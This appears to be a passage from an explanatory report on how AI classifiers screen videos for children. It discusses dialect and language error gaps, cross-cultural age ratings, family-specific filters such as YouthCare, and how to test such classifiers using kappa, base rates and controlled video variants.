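The 25-point gap is less certain than the 16-point gap because there were only 10 unsuitable videos in dialect. Missing four of them is compatible with a true miss rate of about 12% to 74%, so chance alone could explain the gap. The 16-point gap is based on 90 videos and is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

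An error gap also depends on who labels the videos. Suppose 12 of the 18 wrongly flagged dialect videos show the harvest feast, and people from elsewhere relabel those 12 as unsuitable. The dialect group now has 78 suitable videos, of which the classifier flagged 6 (8%), and 22 unsuitable ones, of which it passed 4 (18%). The gaps shrink to about 4 and 3 points, so the measured bias almost disappears, even though the classifier's decisions have not changed and the village's children still can't watch the videos.

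### Errors on videos in other languages

Levi and colleagues report that the models in their brand-safety test, which had F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.91, generally did worse on videos not in English. About 35% of the 1,500 videos were in English, 18% in Arabic, 17% in Spanish, 12% in Japanese, 8% in Portuguese and 6% in German. But the researchers do not publish error rates for each language, so readers cannot calculate how much the rates differ.

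Levi and colleagues give one detailed example, a Japanese video about caffeine addiction that all six models classified as drug content. They attribute the mistake to the word "addiction" and perhaps a weaker grasp of context in Japanese. The policy is another possible cause, because caffeine is medically a drug and the models were answering yes-or-no questions about what each video featured. Testing an English version of the video would have helped to distinguish these causes, because if the models had flagged that too, the mistake would have had little to do with Japanese.

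The dataset is public, so other researchers could calculate the missing error rates, though they could detect only large gaps. German, for example, accounts for about 87 videos, of which perhaps 48 belong to their risk category. If a model caught 90% of those, that rate would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

Speech recognition can also add unsafe words to a transcript. In *‘Beach’ to ‘Bitch’*, a study of YouTube Kids videos, well-known systems often did this with high confidence, so an operator could not remove the errors just by ignoring low-confidence words. The finding shows how a harmless video could become a false positive, but not whether this happens more often to speakers of some dialects or languages.

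In the Philippines, Guillermo, Catapang and Oco (2026) plan to detect YouTube videos that mix Filipino with English and are harmful to children under 13. *An Explainable Multimodal Framework for Detecting Harmful Content in Code-Switched Children's Media*, which sets out their plan for a thesis, reports no results. They aim to collect 500 videos and have at least two people label each one for misinformation, hate speech, violence and sexually suggestive content.

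The project's example is a video with the English title "Let's play" and the Tagalog words "sa apoy" ("with fire") on its soundtrack. An English-only classifier would pass it. A current multilingual model would probably understand such common words if they appeared in its transcript, so the example applies more to older systems. The project's policy may also have a gap, because playing with fire is not obviously misinformation, hate speech, violence or sexual content. A classifier that understood every word might still have no label for the danger.

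Other difficulties could affect current models too. Filipino builds long words by adding pieces to a root, and Guillermo and colleagues explain that standard software for dividing text into tokens often splits these words in the wrong places. They also cite research in which multilingual language models did worse on code-switched text than models fine-tuned for it.

The most informative part of the plan may be a test on a different pair of languages, such as Cebuano and English or Hindi and English. Guillermo and colleagues predict that a pictures-only classifier will lose fewer than 10 points of F1, while a text-only one will lose more than 15. The test would help separate failures of language from failures to understand pictures. It might still underestimate the second kind, since two sets of videos can differ in language without differing much in the customs they show, and a custom like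 the harvest feast would be hard to interpret from the pictures alone.

The researchers acknowledge that the labellers' cultural background may influence their decisions. They plan to measure how often the labellers agree, which helps find vague rules. But labellers who share a background can make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be high.

### When the meaning is not on the screen

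Some videos are hard to judge because their meaning depends on an allusion that only certain viewers recognise. *ViMU* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested 16 models on 588 such short videos from YouTube, TikTok and the Chinese platform Bilibili. In one, a young woman in a school-style uniform moves her arms awkwardly on a stage. The soundtrack is "Erika", a German army song, and someone has added a picture of a dog in a hat. The combination turns an ordinary clip into a joke about Nazi imagery. A model could accurately describe the dance, the dog and the song separately without recognising the joke.

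The models had four tasks. They explained the video's meaning in their own words, chose which parts of the video supported that meaning, and then picked from five categories of rhetorical device and five categories of social message. More than one category could be right. The table shows the five models with the best averages, plus GPT-5.4-mini:

| Model | Explanation | Evidence | Rhetorical device | Social message | Average |
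|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 65% | 60% | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 58% | 64% | 35% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63% | 60% | 38% | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 68% | 17% | 21% | 45% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 63% | 53% | 34% | 28% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 64% | 4% | 12% | 37% |

When classifying rhetorical devices, many models chose "literal or direct" too often and "implicit or coded social framing" too rarely. When classifying social messages, most chose "emotional attitude" too often and missed signals of identity or ideology. Extra guidance in the prompt barely changed these errors.

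In a child-safety classifier, the same tendency could cause false negatives, for example when a cheerful clip contains a coded insult to an ethnic group. It could also cause false positives, for example if the classifier reads the harvest feast literally, as a man with a knife killing an animal in front of children. That reading is true but leaves out what the villagers are doing.

The models probably understood more than their low scores on the last two tasks indicate. GPT-5.2 scored 73% when it explained the videos freely but only 17% when it had to name the rhetorical device. It may often have understood a joke without putting it in the category Li and Wang expected. A classifier has to take a similar step, though, when it connects what it has understood to a rule in the policy.

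ViMU also has weaknesses as evidence about culture. GPT-5.4 drafted the labels and five human experts checked them, so the labels may partly reflect how one model interprets the videos. Li and Wang removed videos that viewers could not understand without strong outside context, which probably excluded some of the most culturally specific ones. The videos were also not chosen for children. Models often missed coded meanings, but none of the published scores compares cultures or languages, so it is unclear which groups' coded meanings they missed most.

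Li and Wang mention another test, AVMeme Exam (Jiang and colleagues, 2026), that addresses cultural differences more directly. It uses internet memes that have sound and come from several languages and cultures. Its questions are multiple-choice, and Li and Wang object that such options can reveal the interpretation the model was supposed to find.

### Explicit songs in Hindi, Bhojpuri and Punjabi

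In October 2026 the Indian broadcaster NDTV published *153 Songs In 30 Days*, a test that found unsuitable material reaching minors on YouTube. It describes hundreds of songs in Hindi, Bhojpuri and Punjabi with lyrics about sexual acts, and concludes that YouTube's safeguards are struggling to keep explicit AI-generated music away from minors.

The test does not show which classifier failed, or whether a classifier checked the songs at all. Speech recognition may have failed on lyrics in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. The model may not have known the slang, or the policy may have been more lenient about lyrics than about pictures. A classifier may also have scored the songs high, but still below its threshold. The result also does not establish a gap in error rates between languages, which would require a comparison with similar songs in English or another language.

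Music is hard to classify in any language because classifiers have few official ratings to learn from. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026), a study of Spanish-language lyrics, describes music as the only major medium without mandatory, detailed age ratings.

Nath, in *Allahabad High Court seeks response from Google, Meta on PIL*, reports that petitioners in India gave the court samples of songs with obscene titles and lyrics and objected that children could freely access such content. The petitioners wanted more protection, so it would be wrong to explain the case as a difference in values between India and an American company. A company that left the songs up out of respect for local culture would have misunderstood the complaint.

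### How age ratings differ between countries

Films offer better evidence of cultural differences in standards, because official bodies in many countries rate the same titles. Price, Palsson and Gentile analysed international ratings for more than 1,000 films, using detailed records of how much sex, violence and profanity each contained. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. Across all the countries, the United States and Asian countries gave the most weight to sex, while Scandinavian countries gave the least to sex and the most to violence.

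A policy modelled on American film ratings could therefore seem wrong to many Swedish parents, because it would flag nudity they consider harmless and pass violence they would rather their children didn't see.

Stephen Follows, who analyses film industry data, found a similar pattern when he measured the correlation between a film's rating and how much violence it contains. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rise exactly in line with violence, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

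| Country | Correlation between rating and violence |
|---|---|
| Finland | 0.72 |
| Sweden | 0.71 |
| Denmark | 0.68 |
| Italy | 0.38 |
| Singapore | 0.37 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.37 |

Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in ratings that goes along with violence, which is about 52% in Finland and 14% in the United Arab Emirates. Stephen Follows suggests that a low correlation reflects a more permissive attitude to violence, but a country that gave nearly every film a strict rating would also have a low correlation. *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, his companion analysis of 5,918 films and 44 countries, adds that films may have different versions around the world. If censors cut the violent scenes before release, a mild rating might be accurate for the version local audiences saw.

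Ratings can differ for reasons other than culture. *QwenSafe* (2026), a paper on rating apps automatically, found that the game The Sims FreePlay was rated R18+ on Android and 15+ on Apple's iOS in the same region. The game and its screenshots were identical, but the two app stores ask developers different questions. The stores can also give the same rating for different reasons. Netflix is rated 12+ in both, but Android's only stated reason is in-app purchases, while Apple lists violence, profanity, nudity and several other things. Differences between national ratings may also come partly from how each rating form is worded.

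Film ratings can also test whether a model can apply more than one country's standards. *CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026) collected 1,012 films with official ratings from ten countries, including Brazil, Germany, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Nine language models had to predict each country's rating from the film's subtitles, which came in English, Arabic, Indonesian, Persian, Romanian and Vietnamese.

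This design separates two of the problems in the harvest example. If a model predicts Sweden's rating correctly from English subtitles but not from Persian ones, the language is the likely cause. If it predicts the American rating correctly from English subtitles but gets the Swedish one wrong, it probably doesn't know or apply the Swedish standard. Nayeem and colleagues found that consistency across languages depended heavily on the model and the language, and that a model's rating errors followed different patterns in different countries.

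However, subtitles leave out most of what matters in a children's video. In the harvest film, they would include the blessing but leave out the goat. None of the ten countries is in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia, because the researchers could only use countries with ratings for every film. In a separate task, models must give the youngest suitable age, and the right answer is Common Sense Media's recommendation. A model could therefore do well by learning the standards of one American organisation.

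### Should some rules be the same for every child?

Respect for cultural differences can go too far. A hot stove burns a child in any country, so Pip's cartoon sets a bad example everywhere. Price and colleagues say there is stronger evidence that violence harms children than that sex or profanity does, so they find the American ratings puzzling. If they are right, a classifier that copied a local standard could protect children less well than one that followed the evidence.

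Countries disagree about how much weight to give violence, but in every country Follows compared, more violent films tended to get stricter ratings. Even the lowest correlation he found between violence and ratings was positive.

It is harder to agree on what counts as violence. Evidence that violent films can harm children doesn't show that a seven-year-old is harmed by watching a grandfather kill a goat for dinner, especially if the child has seen it before and knows why it happens. Someone would still have to decide whether a global rule against violence covers the killing, and that decision could bring back the cultural assumptions the rule was meant to avoid.

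A common rule is therefore easiest to defend when the danger depends little on how the child interprets the scene, as with an invitation to play with a knife or light a stove. It is harder to defend for swearing, nudity and the slaughter of animals for food, where the effect may depend more on what the child already knows. Even within the village, some families might not want a seven-year-old to watch the slaughter.

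A classifier can also apply a rule unequally even when everyone agrees on the rule. Parents in the village and policy writers abroad would all want to block the cousin's invitation. If the classifier detects it in English but not in dialect, the village's children get less protection.

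## Whose standard should apply when families differ?

Even neighbours in the village can disagree about whether a child should watch the harvest film. An operator can apply one standard to every child or let each family set its own. Language models make family-specific standards much easier to offer, because a parent's wishes can go into the instructions as ordinary text.

### How much do parents disagree?

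The best survey evidence is American and fairly old. Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study* (2011) describes surveys of 2,392 parents that the psychologist Douglas Gentile led between 2007 and 2009. The researchers asked at what age children could see various types of content. Parents disagreed on the ages, and regular churchgoers were one group whose answers stood out.

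Gentile concluded that age ratings must be invalid if parents don't agree on the ages. This conclusion goes too far, because the university's summary doesn't show how widely the answers varied. If most parents' answers were within a year or two of each other, an age rating would still be useful. The surveys also suggest a partial solution, since 76% of parents wanted detailed content ratings as well as age ratings. "A kitten walks across a lit stove" accurately describes Pip's cartoon for every family, including those that would let a child watch it.

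People seem to agree more about the worst material. *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings* found that parents agreed with the entertainment industry when it rated a product as inappropriate for children. They often disagreed when it rated a product as suitable for children of a particular age, mainly because of violence, and they were most concerned about products for adolescents. The study compared parents with the industry and not with one another, but it suggests that a shared standard is easier to set for extreme content than for less extreme content.

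A child's parents can also have different rules. *Four hours with dad, but 10 minutes with mom* (2024) followed 210 American couples on low to moderate incomes after the birth of their first child. When the children were two, only 33% of couples described similar limits on media use, so an app that asks only one parent may not learn the household's rule. The limits were mostly on time, and no parent mentioned the quality of the programmes, so the study doesn't show how often a mother and father would disagree about a particular video.

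A more detailed study, *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026), interviewed 24 parents about invented conversations between a child and a chatbot. In one, the child asks whether it is safe to play with fire or knives while a parent watches, and the chatbot recommends learning under supervision. One parent wanted to remove every mention of children using fire, even under supervision. Parents who had the same worry about an answer often wanted different changes to it. However, the researchers chose these conversations because they had divided an earlier group of four parents, so the study can't show how common such disagreements are.

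### How YouthCare works

*YouthCare* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets a parent and child set the standard together. The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, first interviewed 11 parent-child pairs, with children aged 8 to 15.

All the parents wanted to block violence, pornography and negative themes, but their other wishes varied. One worried about entertainment videos, another wanted videos on history and politics, and a third preferred art and news. The children wanted a say, but several disliked discussing their tastes face to face. One child said such discussions "usually end up going their ways", meaning the parents' way.

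YouthCare therefore uses a chatbot as a go-between, on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The process has five steps:

1. The parent or the child gives keywords a weight from −2 ("strongly dislike") to 2 ("strongly like"). Either can also send example videos and mark them suitable or unsuitable, and GPT-4o works out keywords and weights from the frames and transcript.
2. The chatbot shows the list to the other person, who can accept it or ask for changes.
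3. If they disagree, the chatbot asks each of them for reasons. A child might want "games" at 2 because friends talk about them, while the mother wants −2 because homework suffers.
4. The chatbot passes each person's reasons to the other and asks whether they want to change anything. It repeats this until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds, in which case the existing list stands.
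5. GPT-4o judges each new video against the shared list and against a set of common guidelines.

The model scores how strongly each keyword on the shared list applies to the video, from −2 ("very low") to 2 ("very high"), and the software shows where the scores differ from the family's weights. The common guidelines draw on American film and television ratings and on Chinese rules about what minors may see online. The model uses these guidelines to suggest an age group and describe any risks and educational value. The family sees both results before deciding whether to watch.

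A keyword can't express an exception. If a family gives "fire" a weight of −2, a lesson on fire safety and Pip's walk across the stove could both count as mismatches. A mismatch can also be harmless. If the family gives "science" a weight of 2, a good film about painting would fall short on that keyword.

Written rules can be more precise. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) describes a tool for filtering YouTube comments. Each filter has a general description and separate positive and negative rules. A parent could use this format to write "flag characters who climb on a stove, unless the video makes the danger clear". In an experiment with 16 people, all preferred guiding the tool's revisions of their filter to having it revised automatically.

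### What the trial measured

Ten parent-child pairs tried YouthCare in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. Five of the pairs had already taken part in the interviews that shaped its design. Eight pairs (80%) agreed on a list within the ten minutes available. With so few pairs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

An agreement between a parent and child doesn't prove that both were happy with it, because the child may have given in. The children usually proposed their preferences first and the parents made small changes, which is mildly reassuring. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes parents and children negotiate as equals, when parents have more power.

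On a five-point scale, parents rated YouthCare's video screening 4.74 on average and children rated it 4.46. Each figure averages answers to five questions about how accurate and complete the results seemed and how easy the tool was to use. But a 14-year-old said that YouthCare was "exaggerating minor risks", and some parents reported that an alert about a small amount of violence made them anxious. One parent found that the tool treated "critical examples" as negative content, presumably meaning scenes that showed bad behaviour in order to criticise it. Another said that it missed educational elements.

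High ratings could easily coexist with poor accuracy, because each person screened only 4.45 videos on average. Suppose that one video in ten is unsuitable and that the classifier misses half of those. Each video then has a 5% chance of being an unsuitable one that the classifier passes. The chance that a user encounters no such video is

0.95^4.45 = 0.80, or 80%.

Four users in five would therefore see no false negatives, even though recall was only 50%. The others might not notice theirs, since the tool is meant to save people from watching each video first. Users can more easily tell when a warning is exaggerated, especially on videos they already know, so it makes sense that several complaints were about exaggerated warnings.

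GPT-4o missed most of the sensitive videos in TikTok's test. YouthCare uses different instructions, so it may do better, but nobody measured what share of sensitive videos it catches. Zhao and colleagues warn that distracting visuals and frequent scene changes could mislead the model, but their trial did not test either effect.

Researchers can measure how accurate a personal filter is by comparing its decisions with the user's own. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people without programming experience each labelled 100 YouTube comments as wanted or unwanted. They then had up to 15 minutes to build each of three filters, one by labelling examples, one by writing rules and one by instructing a language model. The language model gave the best results overall because it caught more of the unwanted comments with similar precision.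 But its precision and recall often stopped improving within the first five minutes.

The participants found labelling easiest when they recognised what they disliked but couldn't define it. Similarly, all ten parents who used YouthCare gave the example-video method full marks for meeting their needs, while most gave the keyword method 4 out of 5, and one said it was hard to put those needs into words. But with example videos, the model sometimes missed keywords that mattered to the family.

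The families in the YouthCare trial were also unusual. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who already knew about the risks of online video and wanted to address them. Seven of the ten parents had a degree, five were teachers and nine were mothers. The researchers expect that single parents, poorer families and grandparents who look after children may find the negotiation tedious. They may have the least time to check videos themselves, but the trial can't show whether the tool would help them.

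A service with personal settings still needs a good default, since many children may never get anything else. *SET-PAiREd* (2025), a study of a learning robot that uses AI-generated material, found that some parents enthusiastically customised the material, while others considered this a burden even when they had time.

### The case for letting families decide

Parents know things about their children that no general policy can include. A cartoon about a lost dog may suit most five-year-olds but upset one whose dog died last week. A nervous ten-year-old may be frightened by scenes that a younger sister enjoys.

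If parents in one country disagree about the right age for a type of content, even a national standard will be too strict for some families and too lenient for others. A personal standard could avoid both problems if the classifier interprets the video correctly.

Personal standards can change, however. Mommyhood101's *Sex and Violence in Movies* describes an experiment by Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2014), in which parents who saw repeated clips of sex or violence became increasingly willing to let their children watch the films. A parent who reviews flagged videos every evening might become more lenient in the same way. Writing down the rules in advance could help, as long as the parent doesn't keep revising them.

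### What if parents block something a child needs?

A parent can choose rules that harm the child. The danger is greatest when the rules block information about puberty, sexual abuse, mental illness or the family's own religion, because a child who feels unable to ask about these subjects at home may look for answers online.

In *Parental sexual health development support for emerging adolescents*, a study from western New York State, a mother recalls that her son searched for something like "pregnancy" and found a YouTube video with people dressed as Spider-Man and a pregnant Spider Girl, which horrified her. A filter that blocked every video about pregnancy would have spared him this one, but it would also have removed any straightforward explanation he might have been looking for. A classifier that can tell the two apart would serve him better than a keyword filter.

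Parents could reply that they are entitled to explain such things themselves, when they choose. This argument is reasonable when a five-year-old asks where babies come from. It is much weaker for a 14-year-old, and it fails if the child needs help because of something a parent has done.

Giving the child a say, as YouthCare does, only partly solves this. A child who wants videos about depression would have to propose the keyword, and some children would rather leave it out because the chatbot would show it to the parent.

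### Privacy and dependence

Reports about what a child watches can make the child feel constantly monitored, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this could damage trust. One boy in their interviews was already deleting his viewing history. YouthCare's long-term reports therefore give parents averages and trends instead of a list of videos.

Averages protect privacy only when they cover enough videos. If a child watches one video in a week, the weekly average is that video's score. In the trial, participants screened so few videos that the long-term summaries looked much like the reports on single videos. Even with many videos, a sudden rise in the "depression" or "dating" score could reveal something a teenager wanted to keep private.

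Alerts are less intrusive than full reports. Most parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed preferred being notified about worrying activity to supervising every conversation. The study did not ask children, who may disagree. *Children, Parents, and Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) cites research in which parents and older children agreed that children should have some privacy online but often disagreed about how much.

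Alerts also make false positives more serious. As described earlier, two models classified a video about a lawn-care company as drug content. That mistake would hide a harmless video on a platform, whereas a parent who received an alert would read that their child had been watching videos about drugs. An operator could reduce the damage by including the reason for each alert and, at least for older children and less serious risks, letting the child respond before the parent sees it.

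Families may also stop making their own judgements. Parents may pay less attention to what their children watch, and children may not learn to recognise a bad video. Driscoll and colleagues cite earlier research in which relying too much on restrictions held back children's ability to regulate themselves. We don't know whether YouthCare has this effect, since nobody in the trial used it for longer than an hour. Some families reconsidered their preferences after seeing the results, which is one sign of the opposite effect. A tool that explains its warnings might teach a child more than one that silently removes videos.

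### A common minimum

An operator doesn't have to choose between one standard for everyone and complete freedom for each family. It can set a common limit for a few dangers and let families be stricter but not more lenient. If the classifier scores each type of content from 0 to 4 and flags anything above the limit, the limit for a family is

limit applied = the lower of the family's limit and the common limit.

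Suppose the common limit for dangerous acts that a child could copy is 1, and there is no common limit for the slaughter of animals for food. A strict family sets both of its own limits at 0 and a lenient family sets both at 4:

| Video | Score | Strict family | Lenient family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pip walks across the stove | Copyable danger: 3 | Flagged | Flagged |
| The cousin invites children to try the knife | Copyable danger: 4 | Flagged | Flagged |
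| The grandfather slaughters the goat | Slaughter for food: 3 | Flagged | Passed |

The common limit protects the lenient family's child from the stove and the knife, while each family decides for itself about the goat. This works only if the scores are right. If the model misses the stove and scores Pip's cartoon 0 for danger, the video passes under both families' rules.

YouthCare's common guidelines are weaker than a minimum of this kind because they produce advice that a family can ignore. They are also much broader, since they come from rating systems that cover swearing and nudity as well as physical danger. A binding minimum would need to be narrower, or it would replace the families' standards with the operator's.

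A common minimum could also protect access to information. For example, an operator could prevent families from blocking reliable information about how to get help with abuse, or let parents block certain health topics only below a given age. This would address the strongest objection to personal filters, but would be more controversial than a rule about stoves because the operator would overrule parents who want to be stricter.

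Disagreements above the minimum still need a rule. If both parents must approve a video and each accepts 80% of videos, the child can watch between 60% and 80% of them, depending on how much the parents' choices overlap. Averaging the weights can give a result neither person wanted, as when −2 and 2 average to 0. YouthCare keeps the existing list when negotiations fail, which may favour whoever proposed that list.

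A parent and child could also watch a disputed video together. In *TV Ratings A Guide for Parents*, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that parents watch with their children as often as possible, and notes that most streaming videos online have no rating. Parents can't watch everything, but a classifier could help them choose which videos to watch with their child. A mistaken warning would then take a few minutes of the family's time instead of keeping the child from a good video.

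## How should such a classifier be tested?

A test compares the classifier's verdicts with labels, the verdicts people gave on the same videos. Because informed people can disagree, the operator must first decide whose verdicts count. Parents in the village are the right judges of whether local children should see the harvest film. For minimum standards shared across communities, such as a rule against dangerous acts a child could copy, child safety specialists may be better judges.

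Labellers should watch the whole video with sound, even if the classifier receives only a few frames. If they skim Pip's cartoon, they can miss the same three seconds showing the stove that the classifier missed, and the test will then count the classifier's mistake as correct.

### Measuring agreement

At least two people should label each video without consulting each other. The percentage of videos on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

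κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. Suppose two parents label 100 videos:

| | Parent B: unsuitable | Parent B: suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A: unsuitable | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Parent A: suitable | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 videos. If each had assigned the same number of each label at random, they would both have said "unsuitable" for 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of videos and "suitable" for 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, so chance agreement is 71%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or 0.48.

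Kappa also depends on how common unsuitable videos are. If the parents had agreed that 40 videos were unsuitable and 45 were suitable, and still disagreed on 15, kappa would have been 0.70. It is therefore best to publish the whole table.

Agreement between human labelers gives a sense of how well a model could do. For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) had two native speakers in each of France, Italy and Sweden study the same rules and label 100 videos per country as harmful or harmless to minors. The pairs agreed on 80% of the videos, with a kappa of 0.54 overall, 0.42 in France and 0.65 in Italy. The best of four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a kappa of 0.42 with the final labels, which is modest but not far below the agreement between the human labelers.

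A very good model could agree with the final labels more closely than the two labellers had agreed with each other, so the human kappa is not a strict ceiling for the model, although Saffari and Pierri treat it as one. The labellers discussed their disagreements before settling the final labels, which may therefore be more accurate than either person's first attempt.

### When informed judges disagree

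Discussion works better when one labeller has missed something, such as the stove, than when both saw the goat and disagree about whether a seven-year-old should see it. Saffari and Pierri's labellers settled all 59 of their disagreements in joint sessions, and the child-education experts who labelled CAVSR also talked until they agreed. Labels settled this way look as certain as those nobody questioned, though some may just reflect which labeller was more persuasive. Mi and colleagues don't report how often their experts agreed before discussion, so readers can't tell how many of the CAVSR labels were contested.

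Another option is to discard the disputed cases, as Wu and colleagues did with questions their annotators could not agree on. This makes the answers cleaner, but it also makes the test easier and removes the borderline videos that an operator most needs to know about.

It is usually better to keep every vote, because passing a video that seven in ten informed parents would block is not the same kind of mistake as passing one that all ten would block. The operator can report results separately for videos with unanimous and divided votes. If the votes split by group, for example between parents in the village and parents elsewhere, the video needs a separate label for each audience.

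### The study of 19,422 YouTube videos

*Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024) compared a multimodal model with human labellers on a much larger scale. The researchers used search terms, lists of channels and earlier datasets to find videos that were likely to be harmful, in categories ranging from clickbait to self-harm. The videos were not specifically for children. GPT-4-Turbo received 14 frames, a thumbnail, and the title, channel name, description and transcript. It judged each video three times, and the majority verdict counted. Three crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) also judged each video.

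The researchers compared both with the labels of ten trained annotators:

| | Crowdworkers | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Harmful videos flagged (recall) | 75% | 64% |
| Harmless videos flagged | 71% | 25% |
| Macro-F1 on six harm categories | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The equal accuracy of the crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo is misleading. Crowdworkers flagged harmless videos almost as often as harmful ones, so their verdicts carried very little information. GPT-4-Turbo distinguished the two to some extent, but it missed more than a third of the harmful videos. Labeling every video harmful would have been 81% accurate, because most of the videos were harmful.

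The reference labels are weak in places too. The first version of the paper called the annotators domain experts, while the revised version calls them trained annotators. They were communication undergraduates who could skim any video longer than five minutes, and most videos had only one annotator. On the 11% that two people labelled, they agreed 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.37. Jo and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the large share of harmful videos. That can't be the whole explanation, since 88% agreement with 81% harmful videos would give a kappa of about 0.61. Averaging over six groups of labels may also have contributed, because some groups may have been more lopsided than others.

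More training for the annotators raised agreement on hate and harassment from 59% to 85%. Some of that gain may reflect a clearer shared convention, which makes labels more consistent but doesn't show that the convention is right.

Newer models did somewhat better on a sample of 1,660 of the videos. GPT-5-mini was 69% accurate and Gemini-3-flash-lite was 71% accurate. GPT-4o scored 74%, but it wrongly flagged 51% of the harmless videos. On another set, where the harmless videos came from searches such as "nature walk", it wrongly flagged 2%. The choice of harmless videos can therefore greatly change how well a classifier appears to perform. A good test for a children's service needs harmless videos that are difficult to classify, such as a lesson on fire safety, as well as ordinary counting songs.

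### The base rate

Unsuitable videos are usually much rarer on a real service than in a balanced test set such as TikTok's, where half the videos belong to the category under test. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of suitable videos, and the base rate, meaning the share of videos on the service that are unsuitable, is 1%. Out of 10,000 videos, it produces

correct flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90

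false flags: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

precision: 90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15%.

On a balanced test set of 10,000 videos, the same classifier would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, so its precision would be 95%. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the general formula is

precision = rb ÷ [rb + f(1 − b)].

Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged video. An app that simply hides flagged videos would still offer 95% of the suitable ones, and only 10 of the 9,415 videos it passed would be unsuitable. If each flag sent an alert to a parent, about 85% of the alerts would be false. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%.

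Saffari and Pierri's results show this effect. Gemini's precision was lower on the French videos (50%) than on the Italian ones (80%) because fewer of the French videos were harmful, about a fifth compared with half. The published figures imply that Gemini wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless videos in French (roughly 8%) than in Italian (15%). Its weakness in French was recall, which was 33%, compared with 60% in Italian.

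An operator therefore needs two sets of videos. A random sample from the service gives the base rate and the false-positive rate, if people also label the videos the classifier passed. With 3,000 suitable videos, a false-positive rate of 0.9% would be uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points. But if the base rate is 1%, such a sample would contain only about 30 unsuitable videos, too few to measure recall well. The second set is for measuring recall and includes several hundred unsuitable videos that people have sought out.

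### Changing one thing at a time

To isolate the effect of pace or clutter, a controlled test uses versions of one video that differ in a single respect.

Frame rate is the easiest thing to vary. The operator runs the same video at several frame rates while keeping the detail in each frame constant. Otherwise, under a fixed token budget, adding frames would make each one blurrier. *Video-Index*, which audited 115 video tests, varied detail and frame rate separately. Of the tests it checked this way, 11 benefited more from sharper frames, 3 benefited more from additional frames, and the rest showed little difference.

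Shifting the sampling times is just as informative. If the classifier is given one frame every ten seconds, the operator can run Pip's cartoon ten times, starting the sampling one second later each time. The three-second stove scene will appear in three of the ten runs. If the classifier flags the cartoon only in those three, it can recognize the scene, but the sampled frames usually miss it. If it never flags the cartoon, more frames are unlikely to help.

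To test pace, an editor could make a slow and a fast version of each video with the same events, soundtrack and length, and with the dangerous object on screen for the same total time. People should label both versions again, because a cut can change the meaning, for example by removing the burn that makes the danger clear. Running the classifier on frames taken at its normal rate measures the whole effect of pace. Running it again on frames picked so that every shot appears once measures how much of the effect remains when no shot is missing. The test should also include slow and fast versions of harmless videos, since a classifier may have learned to treat quick cutting as a sign of harm.

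Suppose the results for 200 videos look like this:

| | Right on fast version | Wrong on fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on slow version | 150 | 30 |
| Wrong on slow version | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The evidence that pace matters comes from the 40 videos where only one version was classified correctly. If pace made no difference, these would split about evenly between the two versions, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Some verdicts also change between runs on the same video. GPT-4-Turbo's three runs on each YouTube video agreed well but not perfectly, so the operator should run each version several times.

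To test the effect of clutter, the editor makes a busier version of the video without covering anything that matters, and checks that people can still see the stove easily. For the reverse test, the editor blurs the background of a busy video. If the classifier misses the stove in the cluttered version but finds it when the frames are sharper, the problem is probably lost detail. If sharper frames don't help, distraction is more likely.

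Comparing a classifier's results on text alone with its results on the full input shows how much it uses the pictures. Many tests of video understanding fail this check. *Video-Index* found 35 on which models scored nearly as well without seeing a frame as with the full video. In Saffari and Pierri's audit, Gemini's kappa rose from 0.17 with only the description and transcript to 0.42 with eight frames added. It was 0.38 with the video file, but that version came without the description, so the result doesn't show that eight frames are better than a whole video. Adding frames also substantially changed GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but not those of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B. An operator can also swap the titles. If Pip's cartoon passes as "Learn Numbers with Pip!" and fails as "Cat on a Hot Stove", the classifier is relying on what the uploader wrote.

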